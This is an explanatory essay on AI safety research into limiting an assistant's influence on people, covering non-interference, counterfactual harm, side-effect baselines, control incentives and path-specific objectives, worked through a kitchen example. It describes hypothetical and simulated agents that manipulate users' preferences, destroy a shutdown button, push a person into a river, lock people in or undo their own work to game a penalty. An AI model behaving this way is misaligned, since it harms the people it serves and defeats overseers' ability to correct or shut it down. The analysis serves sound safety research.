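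Mutual information measures influence only if the tester chooses the action at random. An assistant that puts coffee out every morning changes what 45 people in every hundred drink, but it scores 0 bits because its action never varies. Conversely, if the assistant waits for the person's order and then fetches the matching cup, the cup carries 0.971 bits about the drink without affecting it. *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (Datta, Sen and Tschantz, 2018) similarly separates definitions of privacy based on association from those based on causation.

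An influence of only a few bits can still do great harm, because bits don't measure how much an outcome matters. Suppose one of two equally likely actions causes a fatal accident once in a thousand times and the other never does. The choice between them carries only about 0.0005 bits about whether an accident happens, over three hundred times less than the coffee jar. But if the system took the dangerous action once with each of a million people, about a thousand of them would die. A limit on bits also doesn't restrict which message the assistant picks. With 20 bits it can pick any one of about a million messages, and an optimiser will pick the one that raises its score most.

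Differential privacy offers a different measure. It limits how much one person's data can change the output of a computation, and Datta and colleagues write it as a limit on a causal effect. In the kitchen, it would require that no action make any outcome more than e^ε times as likely as another action does, where ε is the tolerance. The jar cuts the probability of tea from 0.60 to 0.15, a factor of 4, so ε would have to be at least 1.39 to permit this. The fatal accident goes from impossible to possible, so no value of ε permits it. This makes the measure much better at catching rare harms, but it still ignores their severity. With ε = 0.1, it would allow an existing 10% risk of death to rise to about 11%.

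### People who react to what they see

Non-interference compares runs in which the protected party's inputs are the same. If those inputs include what people do after seeing the jar, the comparison holds fixed the reaction we want to measure. A specification therefore needs a model of how people respond.

*Verifying Security Policies in Multi-agent Workflows with Loops* (Finkbeiner, Müller and colleagues, 2017) uses two such models to analyse a system in which researchers review conference papers. A researcher with a conflict of interest over a paper must learn nothing about its reviews. In the first model, people are "stubborn" and never let confidential information affect their choices. In the second, they are "causal", meaning that a person makes the same choices in two runs until they observe a difference between the runs, after which their choices may differ. Without some such restriction,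 the checker would report leaks by people acting on secrets they had never seen.

The conference system passes if everyone is stubborn but fails if one reviewer is causal. For example, Anna has a conflict over paper 1, so she may not see its reviews, but she and Ben both review paper 2. Ben, who also reviews paper 1, changes his review of paper 2 during the discussion to match his review of paper 1, and Anna reads it. Finkbeiner, Müller and colleagues built a tool that found this leak automatically. They point out that software cannot fully prevent it, because Ben could email Anna. They suggest assigning reviewers so that nobody who reviews a paper shares another paper with someone who has a conflict over the first.

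Influence can spread through a household in the same way. An assistant might show a coffee advertisement to a flatmate, who makes a pot and offers the person a cup. A model that treats the flatmate as stubborn misses this route. If everyone in the house is causal, an assistant that can't change what any of them perceives can't change what they do either, because each choice can differ only after somebody has perceived a difference.

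The result of a check can depend on how many causal people it allows for. In another of their examples, a student can learn something about other students' grades only if at least two people conspire, so a check that allows for only one causal person would wrongly pass the system. For a restricted class of workflows, they prove that software can decide whether one satisfies the property for any fixed number of causal people and any number of stubborn ones. If the number of causal people has no limit, the question is undecidable. A recommender whose users talk to each other has no obvious small limit on that number.

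### Allowing one channel and no other

Most assistants have to affect somebody to be useful. *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* notes that complete separation is unrealistic in practice, and that the main purpose of information flow theories is to understand which interactions are admissible.

Goguen and Meseguer can already express a policy that allows one channel. They define a channel as a set of commands, A, and require that G's commands outside A do not interfere with G′. If A contains only "show an answer on the screen", the test deletes everything the assistant does except its answers, and what the person sees must stay the same. An assistant that hides the tea and then answers questions fails, because deleting the first action puts the tea back on the shelf. Goguen and Meseguer also allow conditions, so a designer could require, for example, that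 an answer has no effect unless the person has asked a question first.

Channels that pass through somebody else need more care. Suppose the assistant may not write to the person directly but may write to a human reviewer, who may pass its messages on. If the test deletes everything the assistant wrote, the reviewer has nothing to pass on and the person sees something different, so the assistant fails even though it used only the permitted route. The test should keep messages that reached the person through the reviewer. Reid (2019), in *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, thinks a 1992 report from SRI gives the accepted extension of non-interference to policies like this one.

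None of these policies restricts what the assistant sends through the permitted channel. An assistant that is allowed to answer questions is also allowed to give false answers, such as saying that the tea has run out when the cupboard is full.

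## Writing the rule as a comparison with what would otherwise have happened

A causal version of the rule compares the assistant's conduct with a baseline. In the kitchen, the most natural baseline is silence. The rule differs depending on whether the comparison covers the whole population or each person separately.

### Averages and individuals

The average rule requires the protected variable Y to have the same distribution under the action a as under the baseline b:

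P(Y | do(action = a)) = P(Y | do(action = b))

The individual rule requires Y to come out the same in every single case. Let u stand for everything else that matters in a case, including the person, the morning and all chance events, and let Yₐ(u) be the value of Y in that case if the action is a:

Yₐ(u) = Y_b(u) for every u

Putting coffee on the counter breaks both rules. Coffee's share is 85% instead of 40%, so the distributions differ by 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45, and 45 people in every hundred take a drink they would not otherwise have taken.

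Any action that satisfies the individual rule also satisfies the average rule, but not the other way round. Suppose half the population drinks tea and half drinks coffee, and the assistant swaps the labels on the two tins, so that everyone ends up with the other drink. Half the population still drinks coffee, so the distribution is the same, although everyone's drink has changed.

No experiment on choices alone can distinguish this from no effect. If a tester swapped the labels in a random half of the kitchens, coffee's share would be 50% in both halves, just as it would be if the labels made no difference. The tester sees each person on a given morning either with the labels swapped or without, so the experiment can't show whose choices the swap changed.

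Medical statisticians have the same problem when they ask how many patients a treatment makes worse. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) gives limits on the answer. If a share μ₀ of patients does well without the treatment and a share μ₁ does well with it, the share θ who would have done well without it but do badly with it satisfies

max(0, μ₀ − μ₁) ≤ θ ≤ min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁)

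With tea in the place of doing well, the formula gives these limits for the kitchen:

| What the assistant does | Take tea without it | Take tea with it | Moved from tea to coffee | Moved from coffee to tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts coffee out | 60% | 15% | 45% to 60% | 0% to 15% |
| Swaps the labels | 50% | 50% | 0% to 50% | 0% to 50% |

For the swapped labels, the data are compatible with anything from nobody switching to everybody switching. Even for the coffee on the counter, the 45% figure depends on our assumption that seeing coffee never makes anyone choose tea.

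Knowing more about people beforehand narrows the limits, because the tester can calculate them for each group and then average them. If a questionnaire shows who prefers tea, the tester finds that everyone in that group takes tea with the right labels and nobody does with the wrong ones, so both limits for the group are 100%. The limits coincide because everyone in the group behaves alike. *What's the Harm?* (2022) shows that data generally leave an interval, since in some groups people's outcomes will vary both with and without the treatment. For example, if people choose their drink by their mood that morning, a questionnaire about taste will still leave a gap between the limits.

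Records of what people do when nobody assigns them a treatment can also help. In a medical example that *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) examines, the experimental data alone were compatible with no patient being harmed, but adding non-experimental data raised the minimum share of patients harmed to 21%. The *Rejoinder* attributes the unusual precision of this result to hidden regularities in the example, so testers shouldn't count on similar precision elsewhere.

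### Three baselines

Research on impact measures has looked closely at what the baseline should be. An impact measure is a penalty for changing the world more than a task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the score at each step as

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where d measures how far apart the two states are and β sets how much the penalty counts. One of their measures of distance, relative reachability, asks how many situations the system could have brought about from the baseline state but can no longer bring about, or only more slowly.

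Suppose that 40% of people in a town drink coffee when the assistant arrives. A café then opens, which by itself would raise the share to 50% within a year, but with the assistant's help the share reaches 70%. The change caused by the assistant is 30 percentage points if the baseline is the town at the start, and 20 if the baseline is the town as it would have been had the assistant never acted.

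The starting state is a poor baseline because the penalty then includes changes that people make. The assistant could reduce its penalty by keeping people away from the café. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent's task had nothing to do with the dish, but with relative reachability and the starting state as the baseline, it took the sushi off the belt, because a dish that somebody has eaten can't be restored. Researchers call a system clingy if it avoids making changes itself and also stops people from making them.

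The second baseline, what would have happened if the system had never acted, removes this problem. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But this baseline can reward a system for undoing its own good work. In another simulation, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Had the agent never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it lasts. Under most of the penalties that applied to moving the vase, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An assistant that earns a point for reordering tea could likewise hide the packet afterwards, because without the order there would have been no tea in the house.

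A designer can reduce this incentive by giving the assistant points for each day there is tea in the cupboard, rather than for placing the order. The assistant would then lose points by hiding the packet.

A third baseline is what would have happened had the system done nothing at this step, given everything it has done so far. Krakovna and colleagues take this stepwise baseline from work by Turner and colleagues. The system receives a penalty for each action once, when it takes the action, so undoing the action later does not reduce the penalty. With this baseline, the system kept the vase safe and left the sushi alone under all the penalties.

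The simple version can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent is never penalized for it. One remedy is to simulate two futures after every action, one with the action and one without it, and have the agent do nothing from then on in both. The vase breaks only in the future with the action, so the agent is penalized immediately.

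This still gives the system no reason to clean up after itself. Suppose the assistant has to serve coffee to guests in the evening, and any coffee left on the counter will tempt the person at breakfast. The assistant is penalized for the predicted effect on breakfast when it puts the coffee out, whether or not it clears the counter later. Once the guests have gone, leaving the coffee there is the default, so clearing it away brings no reward and may count as a new disturbance.

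Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the rule doesn't penalize the agent for spilling it. Following the road would be a better default, but then somebody has to specify a sensible default for every task.

### A result about interference, and where it stops

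*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines clinginess and proves that one design avoids it. The paper starts from the idea that side effects matter because we may want the system to do something else afterwards. If it breaks a vase today, it can't put flowers in the vase tomorrow. The system therefore earns a bonus for each possible future task that it could still carry out. The bonus is proportional to γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the task would take from the current state and γ is slightly less than 1, so tasks that it could finish sooner count for more.

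On its own, this bonus gives the system an incentive to interfere with what people do. Suppose a person is about to eat a slice of cake. Some future tasks need the cake, so the system earns a larger bonus if it stops the person from eating it. Krakovna and colleagues define the problem by setting the reward for the current task to zero, so that only the bonus counts. There is an interference incentive if some policy then earns more than the baseline policy, which here is to let the person eat.

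Their smallest example has two states, which we can read as "cake" and "no cake". By default, the first turns into the second for good, but the system can prevent this. Preventing it pays whenever

F(cake) > (1 − γ) × F(no cake)

where F is the probability that a future task will call for that state. With γ = 0.99, the system gains by taking the cake away unless tasks that need it are at least a hundred times rarer than tasks that need it gone.

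The solution is to run an imaginary reference agent that follows the baseline policy from the beginning, and to give credit for a future task only when both agents have completed it. If the real agent needs N steps and the reference agent needs N′, the bonus becomes

γ^max(N, N′)

The larger of the two numbers is at least N′, so the bonus is at most γ^N′, which is what the system would get by following the baseline policy. No policy can therefore earn a larger bonus than the baseline. In the sushi restaurant, an agent without the reference interfered once per episode on average, and an agent with it never interfered. When a small neural network estimated the bonus, the averages were 0.64 without the reference and 0.05 with it.

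The proof covers only environments without chance events, and Krakovna and colleagues leave the others to future work. Chance can give the system a reason to interfere. Suppose a person who walks through a room knocks over a vase one time in ten. If the system does nothing, and the reference agent does nothing in a separate simulation with its own chance events, both vases survive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the system keeps the person out of the room, its own vase always survives, and the probability that both survive rises to 0.9. Ignoring delays, the system gains nine percentage points on every task that needs the vase.

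The incentive disappears if both simulations use the same chance events. The two vases then either both survive, with probability 0.9, or both break, and barring the door adds nothing. But this compares outcomes within each individual case, as the individual rule does. That is possible in a simulation, where a programmer can reuse the same random numbers, but not for a real morning, which nobody can rerun.

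### Whether people's reactions count

Suppose a robot pushes a vase into a person's reach, and the person decides to break it. The vase would have survived if the robot had stayed still. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether the breakage counts as an effect of the robot or only of the person.

If the penalty includes what people do in response to the system, the system has a reason to restrict what they do. For example, an assistant that truthfully tells someone the café is open is penalized for whom they meet there and what they do next. It can reduce this penalty by giving answers that don't affect what the person does, or by keeping the person at home.

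If the penalty leaves out people's responses, the system can avoid it by getting somebody to break the vase through persuasion, payment or threats. A rule would have to distinguish a person who breaks the vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it for their own reasons, which is hard without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

Locking people in is also a large departure from the baseline, so a penalty on all departures should include it. This helps if the lock changes more than it prevents, but not if the system has already done something with wide consequences and can cancel most of them by restricting one person.

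When the rule protects a person, the designer can't leave out that person's reactions, because the choice of drink is itself a reaction to the jar. The designer could still limit whose reactions count, for example by including the person and their flatmates but not everybody they later talk to. This limits the system's incentive to keep people's behaviour from changing, but lets it influence the person through people whose reactions aren't counted.

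### Worlds in which the system was never switched on

"Never having acted" also needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues mention one by Armstrong and Levinstein, whose baseline is a world in which nobody ever turned the system on. To include such a world in the system's model, engineers could send the "on" signal through a device that has a tiny chance ε of blocking it. The system would then compare the actual world with the world in which the device blocked the signal.

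People might behave strangely in that world. If ε is one in a million, they may conclude from the failure that their whole understanding of the system is wrong, and panic. Or they may switch it on again, in which case the baseline includes the system. They might also install a competing assistant that puts coffee on every counter. Our assistant could then do the same and appear to have no influence compared with that baseline.

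One way to reduce the panic is to add a more ordinary failure that looks exactly the same. The signal first passes a gate that blocks it one time in a hundred, then the device that blocks it with probability ε. People see only that the system didn't start. The chance that the rare device was responsible is then about 100ε, or one in ten thousand if ε is one in a million, so they will assume the ordinary failure. That happens often enough for them to have plans for it, including a commitment not to try again straight away. The system itself can know the difference, because only the people need to be unable to tell. (If chance really does withhold the system's output now and then, the baseline becomes something that can be observed, an idea used in scoring unread predictions.)

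The arrangement makes behaviour in the baseline more normal, but people are still responding to a failed launch. People waiting for an engineer to repair the assistant might act differently from people who had never heard of it.

### Policies that people can anticipate

So far, an intervention has mostly meant changing an action. Changing the policy can have a different effect, because people may know the policy and respond to it before the system acts.

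Suppose a doctor has advised someone not to drink coffee in the evening, and the assistant tells the doctor each time they do. Without the reports, the person would drink coffee on 30% of evenings. Because they know about the reports, they drink it on 5%.

| Intervention | Evenings with coffee |
|---|---|
| None: the assistant reports, and the person knows | 5% |
| Block tonight's report, without telling the person | 5% |
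| Change the policy to "never report", and tell the person | 30% |

The report comes after the drink, so blocking it can't change what the person drank, and an action-by-action comparison shows no influence. Comparing the policies shows a difference of 25 percentage points, even though on most evenings the assistant does nothing under either policy. A successful threat works the same way, because it changes what someone does without being carried out.

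The same applies to the assistant that puts coffee out only for people who have asked for tea. It only observes the requests as long as nobody knows its policy. Once tea drinkers learn the policy, some may ask for coffee to keep the coffee jar off the counter, and the policy then affects the requests the assistant is observing.

The stepwise baseline can't detect any of this, because it changes one action but not the policy that people expect. A baseline in which the system never acts does change the policy, but the designer still has to specify what people believe in that world. If engineers disable the reports in secret, the person will go on avoiding coffee. To measure the policy's effect, a tester has to announce the change, wait until people believe it, and then compare.

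### From influence to harm

A no-effect rule treats all influence alike. Telling someone that the milk is sour breaks the rule, and so does swapping their tea for something they hate. *Counterfactual harm*, by Richens, Beard and Thompson, offers a measure that depends on how much worse off the person is. The measure builds on the most widely accepted philosophical account of harm, under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it.

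They compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. 80% of patients survive under either treatment. But half the patients that treatment 2 kills would have survived without it, so it harms 10% of all patients, whereas treatment 1 harms nobody.

In general, let U be the person's utility, a the action taken, ā a default action, x the circumstances and y the actual outcome. The harm is

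h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

where the sum runs over the outcomes y\* that the default action might have produced in this very case. The maximum keeps only those in which the person would have been better off. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities exchanged. Richens and colleagues prove that the expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the total gain in expected utility over the default. Both treatments raise survival by 30 percentage points. For treatment 1, that is a benefit of 0.3 with no harm. For treatment 2, it is a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1.

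A system that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the two, so Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty of λ times the harm. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on data from randomised trials, they found that a lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's average effect by only 2%.

In the kitchen example, suppose each person gets a utility of 1 from the drink they prefer and 0 from the other. Compared with silence, the coffee jar causes an expected harm of 0.45, and swapping the labels causes a harm of 1 to everyone. The warning about sour milk causes no harm, although it changes what people drink. Unlike a limit on bits, this measure also takes severity into account.

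A seemingly simpler approach, giving the system a bad score for outcomes that usually involve harm, can fail when the effects of its actions change. Suppose a hospital penalises deaths after treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after treatment 1. If the treatments swap roles in a new group of patients, so that treatment 1 is now the one that kills, the score still favours treatment 1. Richens and colleagues prove that, for any score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the system choose a needlessly harmful action, even if engineers retrain it. The theorem requires only that the outcome matters enough to the person, but it doesn't establish how often such changes occur.

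The measure needs a causal model of what would have happened to each individual, and outcome data alone don't supply one. A trial in which 50% survive without treatment and 80% with it is compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2, so it can't distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2.

Whether an action counts as harm also depends on the default action it is compared with. An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* (2022) considers Alice, who doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she is an acquaintance, the default is to give him nothing, and she has done no harm. If she is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand them over, and she has harmed him. The formula doesn't determine which default applies. Since an action never counts as harmful when compared with itself, a company could make its assistant count as harmless by declaring coffee on the counter to be standard practice.

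Even a sensible default can give a strange answer. If Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, Bob is no worse off than if Alice had left them alone, so by this comparison Alice did not harm him. Richens and colleagues avoid this result with a path-specific comparison, which counts only the effects that don't run through Eve's decision. But for someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture, they use the total comparison, which counts all effects, even though the two cases can have the same causal structure. The designer therefore has to make a moral judgement about which comparison to use.

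Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default level of utility. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when another action could have led to a better one. Richens and colleagues object with the case of an officer who doesn't rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The soldier dies either way, but they argue that this definition still counts the officer's inaction as harm, because its test for causes lets one imagine a rescue while holding fixed that the first sniper didn't fire.

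Neither definition specifies whether to use a person's utility from before or after the system changes what they want. Bob dreaded conspiracy theories until exposure to them made him a believer. That exposure harmed him according to his earlier ratings but benefited him according to his later ones.

A rule against harm also can't replace a no-effect rule when the aim is to keep the record accurate. Suppose someone likes tea and coffee equally, and the assistant always steers them to coffee. They are no worse off, so the harm is zero, but the log now shows a firm preference for coffee that they don't have.

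## Removing the motive to influence instead of the influence

The rules so far limit a system's effects on people, regardless of why it causes them. A designer can instead change the system's score so that influencing people doesn't raise it. The system may still move people from tea to coffee by accident, but it has no incentive to look for ways to do so. The designer also doesn't have to specify which preferences people should have, a task that Farquhar and colleagues call unenviable.

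### Defining the motive

Everitt and colleagues call this motive an instrumental control incentive. To test for one, take a system that follows the best policy for its score. Give one variable, X, the value it would have had if the system had made a different decision, d, but keep the actual decision in place everywhere else. If the expected score changes, the system's influence on X matters to its score. Formally, the system has an instrumental control incentive over X if, under every optimal policy, some decision d gives

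E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here o is what the system has observed, U is its score, X_d is the value X would have had under d, and U_{X_d} is the score with X changed to that value.

In the kitchen, the assistant decides whether to put coffee out and what to guess. Its best policy is to put coffee out and guess "coffee", which is right 85% of the time. If it kept that guess but the person drank what they would have drunk had the assistant stayed silent, the guess would be right only 40% of the time, so the assistant has an incentive to control the person's choice. It has no incentive to control their taste, because taste would have been the same under silence, and substituting that value leaves the guess right 85% of the time.

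The assistant would still benefit from being able to set people's tastes, since it could make everyone prefer coffee and always guess right. An older concept, the value of control, covers any variable that a system would gain by setting at will, so it includes taste. Carey and colleagues object that by this standard a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even though it can't do so.

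The inequality also covers cases where the system does best by leaving people alone. If the jar made only one tea drinker in a thousand switch, the best policy would be to stay silent and guess "tea", because putting coffee out would lower accuracy from 60% to 59.94%. This still counts as an incentive over the choice, although the incentive is to leave the choice undisturbed.

Testing one variable at a time can miss an incentive. Suppose the assistant earns a point if at least one of two flatmates takes coffee. Both prefer tea, but both switch to coffee when the jar is out. If we change one flatmate's drink back to tea, the assistant keeps its point, so it has no incentive to influence either drink alone. But it loses the point if we change both back. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) extends the definition to sets of variables, which covers this case. It also defines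 an "impact incentive", which includes influence that is only a side effect of pursuing the score.

### Finding the motive in a diagram

A designer can often rule out the incentive without knowing any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal influence diagram admits an instrumental control incentive over X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the score. "Admits" means that at least one set of equations that fits the diagram produces the incentive.

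One half of the proof is short. If no path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision doesn't change X. If no path leads from X to the score, changing X doesn't change the score. In both cases, the two sides of the formula are equal. For the other half, Everitt and colleagues show that whenever both paths exist, they can choose equations that produce the incentive.

In the kitchen, a path runs from the action through the choice and the record to the score, so the diagram admits the incentive over the choice and the record but not over taste. In the news feed, a path runs from posts through opinions to clicks, so the diagram admits an incentive to change opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest, for example, that emotional users might be easier to predict, which would give the recommender a reason to show posts that provoke strong emotions.

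One proposal removes the recommender's motive to change the user's opinions by changing how it is scored. A separate model of the user's original preferences predicts how many clicks each post would get, and the recommender is scored on those predicted clicks instead of the real ones. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the score, but the recommender still scores higher by choosing posts that suit the user's original preferences. The method requires the model to predict what the user would click if earlier posts had not affected them.

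The test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and a missing arrow can make it overlook one.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes the incentive from intention. Intention concerns a system's reasons for choosing its policy, while the incentive concerns what optimal policies would gain or lose by controlling the variable. An assistant that has never tried putting coffee out has the incentive but not the intention. But the paper proves that the same graphical criteria apply to both, since a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome helps its score. A designer who breaks every path through the choice therefore rules out both.

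### Ignoring one channel

Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, turned an idea of Chris Olah's into a rule for choosing actions. Let A be the action, B the channel that the system should ignore, and C the outcome. The rule compares the system's current behaviour, d, with an alternative, d′, by using two separate actions:

- Draw A from d, then draw B from P(B | do(A)).
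- Draw A′ from d′, then draw C from P(C | do(A′), do(B)).
- The value of d′, written v_d(d′), is the average of U(C).

The current behaviour d therefore determines the channel, and the alternative determines everything else. The rule accepts d if no alternative has a higher value.

Taylor's example is a system that makes paperclips and has a shutdown button. People press the button if it makes ten. The score rewards paperclips if nobody has pressed the button and shutting down if somebody has:

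| Action | Is the button pressed? | Score with the button pressed | Score with it not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | no | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | yes | 5 | 0 |
| Make ten paperclips | yes | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button and make nine | no | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary maximiser would destroy the button, because the four actions actually lead to scores of 0, 5, 0 and 9. Under Taylor's rule, destroying it is never the best choice, because with the state of the button held fixed, making ten paperclips scores at least as much as destroying the button and making nine.

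No single action satisfies the rule. If the system always makes ten paperclips, people press the button, and shutting down would then score more. If it always shuts down, nobody presses the button, and making ten paperclips would score more. The only solution is to choose between the two actions at random, each with probability one half, which makes each worth 5 by the rule's calculation. The system leaves the button alone, but its actual score is always 0, because it either shuts down when nobody has asked it to or makes paperclips until people press the button.

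In the kitchen example, with the person's choice as the ignored channel, Taylor's rule accepts both an assistant that stays silent and guesses "tea" and one that puts coffee out and guesses "coffee". Putting coffee out leads 85% of people to take it. The rule holds those choices fixed when comparing alternatives, so no alternative can be right more than 85% of the time, and an assistant that already nudges people has no reason to stop.

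*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests determining the channel's state from a separate reference distribution over actions. If the reference is silence, the system gains nothing from the nudge. But this version conditions on the channel's state instead of setting it, and a later comment describes how a system could exploit that by buying a lottery ticket and arranging for the button to be pressed unless it wins. If nobody has pressed the button, the system must have won, so it rates the plan highly in that case. Taylor's do(B) avoids this because setting the button's state directly gives no information about the lottery.

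Taylor's rule can also ignore useful evidence. Suppose the assistant sees a questionnaire about taste before it guesses. The rule's calculation treats the drink as a separate draw, independent of this person's answers. A silent assistant would therefore guess "tea" for everyone, including people who have just written that they prefer coffee. Commenters on Taylor's post disagreed about whether the behavior in a similar example was a fault or what the rule was meant to do.

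### Scoring an action with imputed values

Farquhar and colleagues generalise Taylor's proposal to decisions over several steps. They calculate what the protected variable would have been in each particular case, so the calculation still uses evidence about the person involved. They call a variable delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. Political beliefs are one example, because people may disagree about how to rank them. A market price is another, because the law may forbid a trader from deliberately influencing it.

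The method has four steps:

1. Mark the delicate variables, Z, and treat the rest of the situation as open to influence.
2. Choose a default action, ā, or a default policy that the designer trusts.
3. Estimate the values that Z would have had under the default. Filling in these values is called imputing them.
4. Score each possible action, a, with the imputed values in place of the real ones, and let everything else respond to a as usual.

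An ordinary score is U(a, Z_a), where the action also determines the delicate variables. The path-specific score is

U(a, Z_ā)

Only effects that bypass the delicate variables can now distinguish one action from another. When later actions also matter, the calculation assumes that the system will follow the policy it currently expects to follow.

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to impute the values. To compare them, suppose the assistant has to predict what people in a town will drink in a year's time. Today 40% of them drink coffee, and a new café will raise this to 55% by then even if the assistant does nothing.

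| Method | What it requires | Imputed share of coffee | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline: simulate what happens under the default policy | a good simulation of the town | 55% | coffee |
| State baseline: apply a rule for how the variable usually changes, here five points a year | knowledge of its usual course | 45% | tea |
| Fixed state: keep the current value | a record of that value, and little change | 40% | tea |

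The policy baseline is the most principled method but requires the most knowledge. The fixed state is the simplest, and Everitt and colleagues' model of the user's original preferences is an example of it. Here, though, it rewards the assistant for a guess that will be wrong 55% of the time. With all three methods, the imputed values must not depend on the action, even indirectly, or the incentive comes back.

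### The person on the path

A small simulated world shows how the method works. A system has to reach an ice cream before it melts. It gets a reward of 1 for taking the long path and 10 for taking the short path, but a person is blocking the short path. The system can push the person into a river, which earns no reward in itself but opens the short path.

Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and use the fixed-state method. While the person is on the path, the system calculates as if they will stay there whatever it does. Barging then appears to gain nothing, so the system takes the long path. The researchers also judged the results with a corrected score, hidden from the system, that subtracts 11 points for barging.

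| System | Behaviour | Stated score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | adapts to where the person is | 1.43 on average | 0.9 on average |

The system in the last row sometimes barges by accident. It then takes the short path, because its calculation starts from the person's current position, which is now the river. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the right response in many cases, since the system adapts to what has happened without having planned it. But helping the person out of the water adds nothing to the score, so the system doesn't help.

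In an example this simple, a designer could just penalise barging. The method is meant for cases where nobody can write down a suitable penalty.

### A recommender with less reason to change its users

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in the simulated recommender of Krueger and colleagues, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks choose articles and earn a point for each click. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and those who click return more often. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful. This selection can favour recommenders whose users have become easier to predict.

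The researchers marked preferences as delicate but left loyalty open to influence, because they considered it acceptable to win loyalty through good service. They then based the selection on clicks calculated from imputed preferences:

- The policy baseline used the preferences that users would have developed under random recommendations.
- The state baseline assumed that each user's favourite type of article became slightly more popular with them at every step.
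- The fixed state used the preferences that users had at the start.

Over 100 runs each, all three versions made preferences drift more slowly than ordinary training did, with similar accuracy and no noticeable change in how loyalty developed. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Each version added less than 15% to the training time.

Users' preferences still drifted, as they did even under random recommendations. The method removed the reward for causing drift, but accurate recommendations still caused it as a by-product. In this simulation, users' interests change faster when they see the same topic more often, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them what they already like. Because the researchers programmed how users respond, the experiment doesn't show how much of the drift among real users comes from recommenders having an incentive to cause it.

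### Indifference in the kitchen

In the kitchen example, the method marks the choice as delicate and uses silence as the default. The assistant's guess now earns a point if it matches what the person would have drunk without the coffee jar. The last column adds a 0.01-point bonus for freeing cupboard space, which the assistant can do by leaving the jar on the counter.

| What the assistant does | Ordinary score | Path-specific score | Path-specific score with the bonus |
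|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent, guesses "tea" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Stays silent, guesses "coffee" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Puts coffee out, guesses "tea" | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Puts coffee out, guesses "coffee" | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Without the bonus, putting coffee out no longer raises the best possible score, but it doesn't lower it either, so the assistant is indifferent. With the bonus, it puts coffee out in every kitchen and guesses "tea". 85% of people then take coffee, the same share as when the assistant was nudging them on purpose, so its guess matches what they actually drink only 15% of the time. The wrong guesses don't lower its score, because the score depends on what people would have drunk otherwise.

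A designer could outweigh this bonus by deducting 0.02 points for putting the jar out. But the deduction has to exceed every side benefit the assistant might find, and it amounts to a penalty on the influence itself.

If the designer marks only taste as delicate, the imputed taste is the same as the real one, so the nudge pays as before.

Indifference is enough when influencing people has a downside. A comment under Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) describes a recommender that suggests five posts, one at a time, and loses the user the first time they don't click. The user has a 50% chance of following each link to a cat post. They have only a 40% chance of following the first link to a panda post, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they follow every later panda link.

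| Posts | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if opinions stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A recommender that maximises real clicks shows pandas, while one that ignores the change in opinion shows cats, because panda posts look worse when that change isn't counted. According to the same comment, this approach fails if every available post changes the user's opinions, since the recommender then influences the user whatever it picks.

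### What experiments can't measure

The path-specific score is easy to calculate in the kitchen example because everything happens on one morning. A tester only has to keep the jar in the cupboard to find out what people drink without it. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments generally can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single step.

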